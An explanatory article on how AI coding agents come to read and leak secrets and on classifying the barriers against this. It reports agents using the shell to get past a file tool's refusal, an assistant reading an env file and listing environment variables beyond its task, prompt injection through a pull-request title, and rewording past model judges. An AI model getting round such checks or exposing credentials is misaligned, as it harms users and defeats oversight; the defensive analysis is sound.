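# Barriers between AI agents and secrets: written rules, changeable settings and enforced access boundaries

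## How secrets come within an AI agent's reach

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by using tools, such as a command line or an online service. Many of the tasks people give agents require a secret (or credential), a value that proves identity or gives access. Examples include passwords, API keys (which a program sends to an online service to show whose account it is working for) and access tokens (which a service issues to stand in for a login). An agent that publishes a website needs a key to the hosting account, and the same machine usually holds many other keys that the job does not need. The barrier that keeps the agent from reading or misusing those other keys may be a written instruction, a setting the agent could change or bypass, or a limit enforced by something the agent has no power over.

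### One tool call, from the model to the disk and back

A language model only takes in text and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, passes text to the model, runs the tool calls the model generates and applies whatever permission checks exist. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as the harness around the model, Claude. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the same division at OpenAI, where the model can propose a tool call but cannot execute one.

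*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single call through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, notes on the working folder and the agent's permissions, and finally the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model over the network. The model replies with structured text that names the shell tool and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents.

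The harness may then check a permission rule or ask the user. If nothing stops the command, the harness runs it as an ordinary process on the user's machine. The operating system checks that the user's account may open the file, then supplies the contents, which the command prints. The harness labels the printed text as the result of that call, adds it to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

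Every step on this route works the same way whatever the file contains. If the command had named a file of passwords, the passwords would have ended up in the model's context, the text available to it when it produces its next output.

### Where secrets lie, and why the agent can read them

Programs need secrets when they start, often with nobody there to type them in, so developers leave the values where a program can find them. The usual places are these:

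- Environment variables: named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts in turn. A harness launched from a terminal usually hands the terminal's variables to the commands it runs.
- Environment files, usually with the name `.env`, which store those values between runs. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume, transmit and compromise your .env files* (2026) traces the habit to the "12 Factor App", a set of guidelines under which web software takes its configuration from the environment. On a developer's own machine the values have to come from somewhere, and the file is the most common answer.
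- Key folders in the user's home directory, with the private keys for logging in to other machines and the login files for cloud accounts.
- Configuration files for the agent's own tools.
- Process memory, which holds whatever secrets a running program has loaded. According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, a memory snapshot of Claude Code contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held.

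A build server, which automatically tests and publishes code whenever someone changes it, can hold secrets in most of the same places. It commonly receives publishing tokens and deployment keys as environment variables, which an agent running as part of a build job can inherit.

As agents have spread, tool configuration has come to hold more secrets. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to outside services through small programs called MCP servers or tool servers. Each server has to log in to the service it connects to. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that most servers get their keys from command-line arguments or environment variables, which are often set in a configuration file of the application that hosts the agent. It found this in the official servers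 for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

Writers on the subject usually repeat figures from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey by the security company Astrix. About 88% of the tool servers surveyed needed credentials. About 53% relied on long-lived static API keys or personal access tokens, which people seldom replace, and 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. Of the servers with API keys, 79% took them from environment variables.

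These numbers are less certain than they look. The survey's 5,205 is a count of code repositories, and about 30% of them turned out not to hold a real tool server. Skverer's team had a language model classify each project's README file instead of inspecting the code, and Skverer concedes that the model probably judged the yes-or-no question about credentials inaccurately. A further 26.4% of servers mentioned credentials of a type the model could not identify, so the true share with static keys could be well above 53%. Astrix also released a tool for the problem along with the survey. The exact percentages might be wrong, but it would take a lot of error of this sort to change the finding that static keys are more common than OAuth.

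The agent can reach all these places because ordinary desktop and server systems have long tied file permissions to user accounts, and a program runs under the account of whoever started it. These systems have no separate category for files that the user would open but would not want a program to open. As Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." macOS does ask the user before an application opens certain folders, and many Linux systems restrict one process from reading another's memory, but a key file in the home directory usually has no such protection.

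Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority, meaning that a program has a power because of the account and surroundings it runs in, even though no one granted it that power for the specific act. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. In many harnesses, an installed skill runs on the user's machine and can reach the environment variables, the `.env` file and the cloud login files without requesting access.

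### Where a secret goes after the agent reads it

Secrets first come within an agent's reach in its context, and many get there by accident. Chen and colleagues sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, ran the suspicious ones in isolation with mock credentials, and found 520 that leaked. They attributed 1,371 issues to vulnerable rather than malicious skills, and 1,007 of these were print or logging statements. In an ordinary program, a line that prints a token for debugging shows it to the developer, but an agent's harness captures printed output and feeds it to the model, so the token ends up in the conversation.

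The harness sends the secret, with the rest of the context, to the company that runs the model. It usually does this more than once, because the model keeps nothing between requests. Bolin explains that Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results with each new request. A password read in the first minute of a session is therefore sent with every later request until the session ends or the harness condenses the history into a summary.

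How long the provider keeps data depends on the contract. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Data usage* lists a standard period of 30 days for commercial customers. Consumer data is also kept for 30 days, or for five years if the user lets the company use it to improve its models. Some organisations can arrange for no retention at all, though under Anthropic's *Zero data retention* the company may still keep a session for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation.

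Claude Code also keeps a copy of everything that passes through a tool on the user's disk. According to Anthropic's documentation, it stores this in a plain-text transcript for 30 days by default. Only file permissions protect the transcript, so any other program running under the user's account can normally read it. An agent may also save notes for itself. Claude Code loads the beginning of its memory file into every new session, and the clean-up that deletes old transcripts does not delete memory files. A secret saved in those notes could return to the agent's context weeks after the task that needed it.

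An agent can also write secrets into the project itself. When a developer approves a command and tells Claude Code not to ask again, the harness saves the exact command, including any token in it, in a settings file in the project folder. In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro counted 104,185 copies of this file in public repositories, of which 1,122 (about 1%) contained at least one secret, according to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro also found secrets in transcripts and agent memory files that developers had published with their code, and that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored the commit (the recorded change) that touched the settings file.

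The security company GitGuardian found secrets in roughly 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole, according to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*. The agent may not be the cause, because the people and projects behind those commits may also differ from the GitHub average.

Deleting a secret after it becomes public does little to protect it. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from 107 original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. The reliable remedy is to rotate the secret, which means having the service issue a new value and reject the old one.

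### Disclosure and misuse

The steps on this path so far all involve disclosure, in which a secret reaches a place or person that should not have it. Misuse is a different harm, in which someone or something uses the secret for a purpose that nobody entitled to it wanted. Either can happen without the other. A password can sit in a provider's logs for 30 days and expire there unused. An agent can delete the wrong database with a credential it never saw if a broker, a separate program that holds the credential and makes requests on the agent's behalf, passes on the instruction.

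Disclosure and misuse are closely linked in practice because most API keys and access tokens are bearer credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes these as working for whoever holds them, from any machine, for anything they permit. A hostile party who obtains one needs nothing else to misuse it.

### Overreach, injection and hostile code

An agent can cause either harm without an attacker, by reading, sending or using more than its task requires. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested agents for data leakage, arguing that leakage in ordinary work is a separate problem that research on attacks and misuse does not cover (Singapore AISI, 2026).

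An agent can come across secrets during routine work, as in a case from November 2026 described in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an environment file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The same file held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI provider. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it listed every environment variable on the machine, which exposed more passwords. It afterwards acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

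This account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product observed the sessions. TechRadar names no affected company and reports no independent check, nor any sign that someone used the passwords. The mechanism is ordinary, though. The project's setup contributed to the exposure because somebody had put a token the assistant needed into a file with several it did not need. The assistant also listed the variables without being asked.

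Both halves of the case break the design rule of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access its task requires. This rule is harder to follow for agents than for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking an agent to comment on a particular GitLab issue. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and to access nothing else in the account. No developer could have written that policy in advance, because it depends on a request the user has only just typed, and the next request may require a different policy.

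An attacker can carry out a prompt injection just by writing text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and that leads the agent to act as though the text were an instruction from its user. This is possible because the agent's loop passes instructions and tool results to the model as parts of one prompt. Harnesses label the parts by origin and models give some labels more weight, but Christodorescu and colleagues regard this ranking as probabilistic protection at best. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it comes across, because it learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation. They distinguish useful instructions from injected ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

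Ganesan lists a 2026 incident in which a crafted title on a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) took over several coding agents on build servers. The attacker had no access to the repository's secrets, but the agents did, and they leaked them back through the code-hosting site. In 1988 Norm Hardy described this pattern, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, and named it the confused deputy. In his example, a compiler was allowed to write to a protected system folder but its user was not. The user named the billing file in that folder as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

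Hostile code on the same machine can steal secrets even when the agent is neither careless nor deceived. A malicious software package that a developer installs runs under the developer's account and can directly read the folders where keys are stored. According to Ganesan's summary of the 2025 Nx theft, malicious versions of a developer package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The code also started any AI command-line tools it found installed and made them search for secrets, although it could already read the files itself.

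That limits what any check inside a harness can achieve. The principle of complete mediation requires every access to a protected thing to pass a check. A harness can monitor the tool calls that pass through it, but not necessarily what a command does once it is running, and it cannot monitor a process that something else started. Even some of the agent's own tools may not be covered. The sandbox that Bolin describes, a restricted environment for running commands, applies to the shell tool that Codex supplies, while tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

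## Three kinds of barrier and how to tell them apart

Whether a check in the harness holds depends on what else the agent can do, so we have to define the barriers starting from the agent's powers. An agent's grant is everything it can do with its tools, account rights and credentials without a decision by anyone else. A coding agent's grant usually includes opening files, running shell commands and sending requests with any key it has read. It doesn't include merging code into the main version of a project if a colleague has to approve the merge. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses a similar cut-off to define an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. That effect is the worst outcome within the grant.

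Barriers fall into three kinds according to what they do to this set. The division is a synthesis, and published groupings differ somewhat in where they separate one kind from another.

### What each barrier does to the grant

Let G be the set of operations the agent can perform at a given moment without anyone else's decision, and let x be the operation a barrier should prevent, such as reading a password.

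- A written rule leaves G as it is. It is an instruction in a prompt or a repository file, and only the model's choice of action keeps x from happening.
- A changeable setting takes x out of G, but G still contains a sequence of operations that puts x back or gets the same result another way.
- An enforced boundary takes x out of G and leaves no such sequence, provided that the component enforcing it works as specified.

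The definitions refer to sequences because some operations change what the agent can do next. Editing a settings file can restore an operation that the harness had refused. Reading a password can expand G much further, to include everything the password permits. An agent can also act through other programs. If it can edit a script that a server runs every night under a more powerful account, then anything the script could do is within the agent's reach, unless someone has to review the script first, because the result then depends on that person's decision.

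The proviso about working as specified allows for defects. If an operating system is supposed to refuse access to another account's files but a bug lets a request through, the barrier is still an enforced boundary, and the remedy is to fix the bug. Without the proviso, almost nothing would count as an enforced boundary, since hardly anyone can rule out every bug in an operating system. A rule that covers the file tool but not the shell is a different problem, because it can work exactly as specified and still leave the password within reach.

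### One password, protected three ways

Suppose a developer at an online shop has a project folder on their laptop. Its environment file, `.env`, contains the password to the live production database, which holds customers' orders. The developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in the tax calculation. The agent runs under the developer's account and has a file tool and a shell. The rounding error has nothing to do with the password, but G includes opening the file with either tool and running a program that loads it. Once the agent has the password, it can also log in to the database and change orders.

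The developer might begin by writing "Do not open .env" in the project's instruction file. The harness adds this sentence to the prompt, and G stays the same. The rule may well work, though earlier results collected in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) suggest that such rules lower the rate of unauthorised tool calls without bringing it to zero. But even if the model never chose to open the file, searching the folder for mentions of the database could print the line with the password.

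Next, the developer adds a deny rule to the harness's settings, so the file tool refuses any call on `.env`. The refusal no longer depends on the model, but the shell can still print the file, and the shop's test program still loads it. If the settings file is in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can also delete the rule.

An agent can end up on one of these other routes without bad intentions. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, whose file tool refuses to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used its shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, and the test involved writing a harmless file rather than reading a secret. However, a deny rule on `.env` leaves the same shell route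 open.

Finally, the developer moves the password into a file owned by the separate account that runs the shop's software, and sets the permissions so that only that account can read it. The agent still runs under the developer's account. The operating system checks the account on every attempt to open the file, whether the attempt comes from the file tool, the shell or a test program.

This is an enforced boundary only if G contains no other way to the password. The agent must not be able to become an administrator without someone typing a password, or to make unreviewed changes to code that the shop's account runs. No readable copy of the password may remain in a backup, the project's history or the transcript of an earlier session. The shop's software also must not run under the developer's account. Li and colleagues found that, under all three harnesses they tested, a process could read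 the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. If any of these routes is open, the separate account is only a changeable setting for this password, even if the operating system keeps the accounts separate correctly.

With this separation, the agent can no longer test its work against the live database, but a test database with its own password is enough for fixing a rounding error.

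### Four questions about any protection

In 1972 James P. Anderson set out three criteria for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every access to a protected resource. It has to be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering by whatever it governs, and small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct. Li and colleagues use these criteria to audit defences for agents. With one addition for secrets, they turn into questions a reader can put to any protection:

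1. Who can lift it? The answer has to include anyone who can edit the rule, switch off the program that applies it or grant an exception. If the agent can do any of these alone, the protection is at most a changeable setting.
2. Does it cover every route to the secret? The way to find out is to list the routes, including other tools, other copies and other programs that will act for the agent.
3. Does a fixed rule or a model's judgement decide? An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out in advance what it will refuse. With a model's judgement, the engineer can only try examples.
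4. Does it stop disclosure, misuse or both?

The question about disclosure and misuse is easy to overlook because a protection against one can be mistaken for a protection against the other. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts a reply. If a person must approve the reply before it goes out, the agent cannot send it on its own. But the agent has already read the records, and their contents may get out by another permitted path.

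### How published groupings differ

Ganesan calls one class of failure "in-agent controls", meaning safeguards that run inside the process they should constrain. His examples include settings files in a repository that bypassed a coding agent's trust prompts. Where a safeguard runs is a good clue to who can remove it, but a poorer guide to whether the agent can get around it, since a filter in a separate process doesn't help if the agent can bypass it through the shell.

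The closest match to an enforced boundary is the "agent-inaccessible" check that Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda Data, which uses a version of their design in production. A check is agent-inaccessible if the agent cannot directly read, modify, select, forge or bypass its policy state on the covered path. The paper treats "deterministic" as a separate property, meaning that the same call under the same policies, schema and trusted state always gets the same policy decision. Its guarantees assume that every relevant call takes the covered path through the check, and paths around the check are out of scope. That is reasonable for the designers of one component, but the shop's developer has to find out whether the assumption holds on the laptop.

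Li and colleagues sort 116 operating-system mechanisms by how close agents come to having a working counterpart. They label 26 of them "degraded", meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model following an instruction or on a check that another path bypasses. They consider this the most dangerous category because the system appears protected. The label covers both written rules and changeable settings, which are useful to separate because they need different repairs. Better wording or a better model might help when the agent disregards the sentence about `.env`, but neither prevents shell commands from bypassing the deny rule.

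Other groupings sort barriers by mechanism. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production systems and ranked ways of enforcing a policy by reliability, from the model's own compliance, which they regard as no better than a promise to behave, to enforcement by the operating system or a similar component. Their most reliable class includes operating-system sandboxes, but also `.codeiumignore`, a file in which users of the Windsurf code editor list what its AI should leave alone. Whether that file belongs in the same class as a sandbox depends on whether the agent can edit it or open the listed files through a shell, which a grouping by mechanism does not settle.

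*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) sorts enforcement mainly by AI's role in it, from best-effort compliance through AI guardrails to automation without AI. This helps distinguish fixed rules from judgement, but gives little indication of who can lift a rule.

### Approval prompts and models that judge actions

Suppose the harness asks the developer before it runs any command. Someone other than the agent then decides, so the command leaves G, provided that the agent cannot answer the prompt itself. The usual prompt does not cover every route, because it covers only the command shown on the screen. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) points out that no enforced boundary remains once the tool runs. A developer who approves the shop's tests has also approved whatever files the tests open. If the developer clicks "always allow", later runs need no new decision,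 and the command goes back into G.

Approval can be an enforced boundary if the agent cannot reach the place where a person gives it. In Ganesan's design, which he has not yet fully built, a high-risk request goes to the person's own device. The person signs for exactly one action, and the service checks the signature before accepting the request. Millstone and colleagues require a held call to wait on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. Their released prototype can hold a call this way but does not send it on after approval.

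A second model that judges each action is harder to classify. It may run on a server that the agent cannot touch, so the agent cannot switch it off. But the judge reads text that the agent wrote. If it refuses a command that would print `.env`, the agent can propose the same command with a different explanation. Nobody can show that the judge will refuse every version, because no specification defines which actions it must refuse. The condition that the component "works as specified" therefore has no definite meaning here. The cautious choice is to treat the judge as a changeable setting unless a fixed rule limits what it may approve, in which case the fixed rule is the enforced boundary.

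Li and colleagues examined two such judges, one in Claude Code and one in Codex CLI. Both received the text of the proposed action, and the one in Codex also received tool output and the agent's justification. When the researchers fed them five kinds of failed reply, both judges blocked the action every time. The researchers did not try to talk either judge into approving something harmful, so the weakness is inferred from the design rather than shown by experiment. They also classify model-based monitors more generously. In their audit, such a monitor can be impossible to bypass and safe from tampering, and it falls short only because nobody can fully verify its policy in advance.

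A judge can take context into account in ways that a fixed rule cannot. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project, which may or may not be safe depending on the project. OpenAI's guide supports using review models to spot ambiguous cases and recommend escalation, but says they should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

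### Sandboxes with an exit and files only an administrator can write

A sandbox can hide `.env` from every command that runs inside it. Some commands do not work there, so a harness may offer a way to run a single command outside. If the model can choose this option and the harness carries out the request, leaving the sandbox is an operation in G, and the sandbox is a changeable setting. If the request goes to a person, the sandbox is an enforced boundary with a gate, and the gate's protection depends on how carefully that person reviews the request. If an administrator has removed the option, the boundary has no gate. According to Wang and colleagues, Codex and Gemini CLI both ask the user before they expand the agent's permissions.

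An administrator could also put the deny rule on `.env` in a configuration file that the developer's account can read but not write. The agent could then no longer delete the rule, but it could still print the password through the shell unless the rule also restricted which files shell commands can open. The rule therefore still counts as a changeable setting, although the name fits badly because the agent bypasses the rule without changing it.

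An agent can safely write to a policy file if a limit it cannot change caps what the file can grant. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a policy engine in which the agent turns policies into concrete rules, because it knows the project, and the operating system enforces them. The design requires that the agent's rules not weaken limits set by a higher authority.

### A broker that signs whatever it is asked

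The shop could instead give the password to a broker that passes on whatever query the agent sends. This is an enforced boundary against disclosing the password, but it doesn't prevent misuse, since the agent can still have the broker delete every order. Ubl and Arora describe the same limit in proxies that insert a credential into outgoing requests. Such a proxy stops anyone from copying the secret and using it elsewhere, but generated code can still make unexpected calls with it while the system runs. Their employer, Vercel, sells such a proxy, and admitting this limit does not help it do so.

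The agent can also bypass the broker by logging in directly if an old transcript on the laptop still contains the password. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design that prevents this by making every path for changes reject any credential except the broker's. To follow it, the shop would replace the old password and set the database to accept changes only from the broker.

### The same feature in different deployments

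On the laptop, the deny rule on `.env` was a changeable setting. Suppose the company moves the agent to a hosted service, where the harness and its settings are on a machine the agent cannot reach. The agent has no shell and cannot run code, so it can open files only through the file tool. The same rule is now an enforced boundary against reading the password.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a proxy that puts each tool call through a series of fixed policy checks. It claims that no call can avoid these checks, but explicitly limits the claim to deployments where the proxy is the only connection between the model and the tool server. The claim would not cover an agent that also had a shell with network access.

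Changing modes can have the same effect. In its default mode, Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel. Li and colleagues found that in bypass mode, a shell command could write outside the project folder under all three harnesses. The kind of barrier can even change during a session. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes a configuration tool that blocks the agent from widening its scope but lets it enable a shell, which it could then use to rewrite the configuration file directly.

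A barrier's kind is also different from its strength. An approval request on the developer's phone can be an enforced boundary and still be weak if the developer approves everything. If a model follows the sentence about `.env` in 999 sessions out of 1,000, that sentence might prevent more leaks in ordinary work than the approval request does, although it removes nothing from G.

How a barrier can fail, and how to look for the failure, depends on its kind. A written rule fails when the model doesn't follow it, and testers can only estimate how often that will happen. A changeable setting fails when the agent takes another route, which an engineer can often find beforehand by listing what the agent can do. An enforced boundary fails because of a defect or a decision by whoever controls it. A more capable model might follow the sentence about `.env` more reliably but also be more likely to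 find the way around the deny rule. Changing the model doesn't change the permissions on a file that belongs to another account.

The table applies the four questions to the shop's database password.

| Protection | Who can lift it | Does it cover every route? | Fixed rule or judgement | What it can stop | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the instruction file | The agent, by not following it | No | The agent's own judgement | Either, if the model complies | Written rule |
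| Deny rule on the file tool; agent has a shell | The agent, if it can write the settings | No, the shell opens the file | Fixed rule | Disclosure through the file tool | Changeable setting |
| Same deny rule; no shell, settings out of reach | Whoever runs the service | Yes, if no other tool opens files | Fixed rule | Disclosure | Enforced boundary |
| File readable only by another account | An administrator or that account | Yes, if no copies or helper programs remain | Fixed rule | Disclosure, and misuse that needs the password | Enforced boundary |
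| Approval prompt in the harness | The user; also the agent, if it can edit the settings | No, an approved program can open other files | A person's judgement | Either, for the command on the screen | Changeable setting |
| Approval on a separate device, checked by the service | The approver | Yes, if the service accepts no other credential | A person's judgement, behind a fixed check | Misuse, for actions that need approval | Enforced boundary |
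| Second model that judges each action | Its operator; the agent may also win approval by rewording | Depends on which actions it sees | A model's judgement | Either, when it judges correctly | Changeable setting, on a cautious reading |
| Sandbox that the agent can leave for one command | The agent | No | Fixed rule, with an exit the agent controls | Disclosure inside the sandbox | Changeable setting |
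| Sandbox that only a person can open | That person | Yes, if all the agent's tools run inside | Fixed rule, with a person at the exit | Disclosure | Enforced boundary |
| Deny rule in a file only an administrator can write; agent has a shell | An administrator | No, unless it also governs the shell | Fixed rule | Disclosure through the file tool | Changeable setting |
| Broker that passes on any request | Whoever runs the broker | Yes, if no copy of the password remains | Fixed rule | Disclosure of the password only | Enforced boundary against disclosure; no barrier to misuse |

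## What written rules prevent and what they do not

A written rule works only if its text reaches the model and the model acts on it, and either step can fail.

### How a rule reaches the model

The company behind a harness writes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every session. Developers usually put their own rules in a text file in the project folder, called `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for Codex CLI and many other agents. When a session starts, the harness copies any of these files it finds into the prompt.

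Some rules never reach the agent. Anthropic explains that Claude Code loads every `CLAUDE.md` in the working folder and the folders above it, but loads one in a subfolder only after the agent opens another file there. By default it reads `AGENTS.md` only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md`, and a file of private notes called `CLAUDE.local.md` counts as a `CLAUDE.md`. If a project keeps its security rules in `AGENTS.md`, a developer who adds private notes therefore stops those rules from loading in their own sessions. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins the files from the project's top folder downwards and stops adding them at a size limit, 32 KiB by default. The rules closest to the code the agent is working on come last, so Codex leaves those out in a large project.

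If the harness doesn't load a rules file automatically, the agent will probably never see it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on projects with a policy on AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs.

According to Bolin, each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and the model gives the most weight to system items, then to developer, user and assistant items in that order. Two unofficial guides, by dak-dev and agentconfig-ing, report that Claude Code and Codex deliver rules files as user messages. If so, a rule in the file has the same rank as the user request it is supposed to restrain. However, the Codex guide gives a different size limit from OpenAI's, so it may be out of date on other points too.

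Whatever the rule's role, everything else in the prompt, including file contents, error messages and the model's own earlier output, also influences the model and can weaken the rule's effect. Nothing checks an action against the rule before the action goes ahead. Anthropic tells developers that Claude treats these instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", that long files reduce adherence, and that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. Contradictions are easy to write by accident. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) searched the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI for instructions that interfere with one another and reported 152 findings, some of which came from language models reading the prompts.

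Written rules work least well when following them means refusing the task. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had done the work. When the rule required them to refuse the work, they complied in none of 118 unaided runs. Quoting the prohibition to them made little difference. Three of the four agents still never refused, and the fourth refused in 3 of 30 runs. A rule against opening a password file usually leaves the task possible, so agents may well follow it more often.

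### When a forbidden tool fits the request best

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how well a written rule works when a request directly conflicts with it. The test used descriptions of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each task gave a model the role of an agent with one job, such as analytics, and showed it 71 to 182 tools, some from its own field and some from a field it was not allowed to use. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pushed the model towards a forbidden tool. A quarter named the forbidden operation, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and a quarter led up to the operation with a harmless first request.

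Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it saw all the tools and was given no rule. In the second, the system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a separate program between the agent and the tools (a proxy) removed the forbidden ones before the model saw the list. The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

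| Model | No rule | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy hides forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to", but in its results those rates are for models given no rule. The written list helped all three models, though how much varied widely between them and also depended on the kind of request. With the list, Haiku's rate fell from 96% to 22% when a message claimed special authority, as in a task where someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. For requests that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen's rate rose from 52% to 58%, so the list gave it no protection there.

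These percentages don't predict how a coding agent will behave in ordinary use. Every task was hostile, and all three models were small. Two are open-weight, and the third is a commercial model that was well behind the leading systems by late 2026. Uppala also tested only one wording of the rule.

Forced tool choice matters even more, because Uppala's setup made the models call a tool on every task and so ruled out the safest response, which was to make no call. An analytics agent that is asked for a refund should decline, but these models had to pick either the forbidden refund tool or a permitted tool that could not help. In a separate test with different tasks, Uppala allowed the models to make no call. With the written list in its prompt, Haiku made no call on 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The tools that Qwen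 and Llama called were not necessarily forbidden ones. Haiku's 11.5% may therefore overstate how often it would break the rule if it were free to refuse. But Haiku seems to have been reluctant to act at all, since it completed only 19.3% of the legitimate requests in the separate test.

The zeros in the last column follow from the proxy's design rather than the models' behavior. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and hides tools that the role doesn't permit, so the models could not choose them. It checks the role again when a call arrives, in case the model names a tool it was never shown. This is an enforced boundary if the agent has no other way to reach the tools and cannot get a token for a different role. The boundary only separates fields, so an agent with permission to use the payment tools can still refund the wrong customer.

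Millstone and colleagues found a similar gap with rules about handling data. They gave four models a prompt with the same six rules, with and without their outside check on tool calls. Adding the check reduced the rate of rule violations in the recorded exchanges with the tools from 57.6% to 0.2%. The prompt on its own had changed the agents' final answers more than it changed the data they exchanged along the way, so a user who looked only at the answers would have overestimated how well the rules worked. The check also made some of the requested jobs impossible.

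### What a small failure rate adds up to

At Llama's 4% failure rate, an agent given many tasks is likely to fail at least once. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.04, this chance passes one half at the 17th task and reaches about 87% by the 50th (1 − 0.96^50). The 4% comes from only 200 tasks and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 7.7%, so the chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks could be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

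The calculation covers 50 hostile tasks like Uppala's. If a rule fails on average once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure, which can be enough to expose a secret, is about 5% over 50 tasks and 63% over 1,000.

Failures are probably not independent, because they tend to cluster around particular requests. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested whether forged notices could make models delete files, repeating each notice ten times. GPT-4o-mini deleted files in 10 of 500 trials, an average of 2%, but all ten deletions came from the same one of the 50 notices.

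Suppose instead that one kind of request in 25 always defeats a rule and the others never do. The average failure rate is still 4%. A team that makes a single kind of request 50 times then has a 4% chance of any failure, compared with 87% if failures were independent, but if one request fails, all 50 do. The expected number of failures is two in both cases. An attacker, however, doesn't pick wordings at random and can keep using one that works.

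The failure rate may also rise during a session. According to Dhuri's summary, McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found in an exploratory analysis that the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions.

### A rules file in ordinary coding work

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how a rules file affects coding agents when they handle requests from well-meaning people, which take up most of their time. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive before the run. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) worked on small projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to isolate the file's effect.

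Three of the agents (all but Gemini CLI) also met four temptations:

- A service refused the normal request, and the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use" that would have finished the job.
- The agent's own token had expired. A more powerful token lay in a file the task didn't need, and the service had a destructive administrator function.
- Text in the project or in the service's reply told the agent to send its token to another address.
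- A project file recommended an invented software package for a job that Python's standard library could do.

For each temptation, Dhuri added one relevant rule to the file, which brought its length to between 292 and 310 words. The first three temptations involved requests to a mock service. For these, Dhuri placed a filter, or gate, in front of the service to block and log any request that matched a fixed list of forbidden requests.

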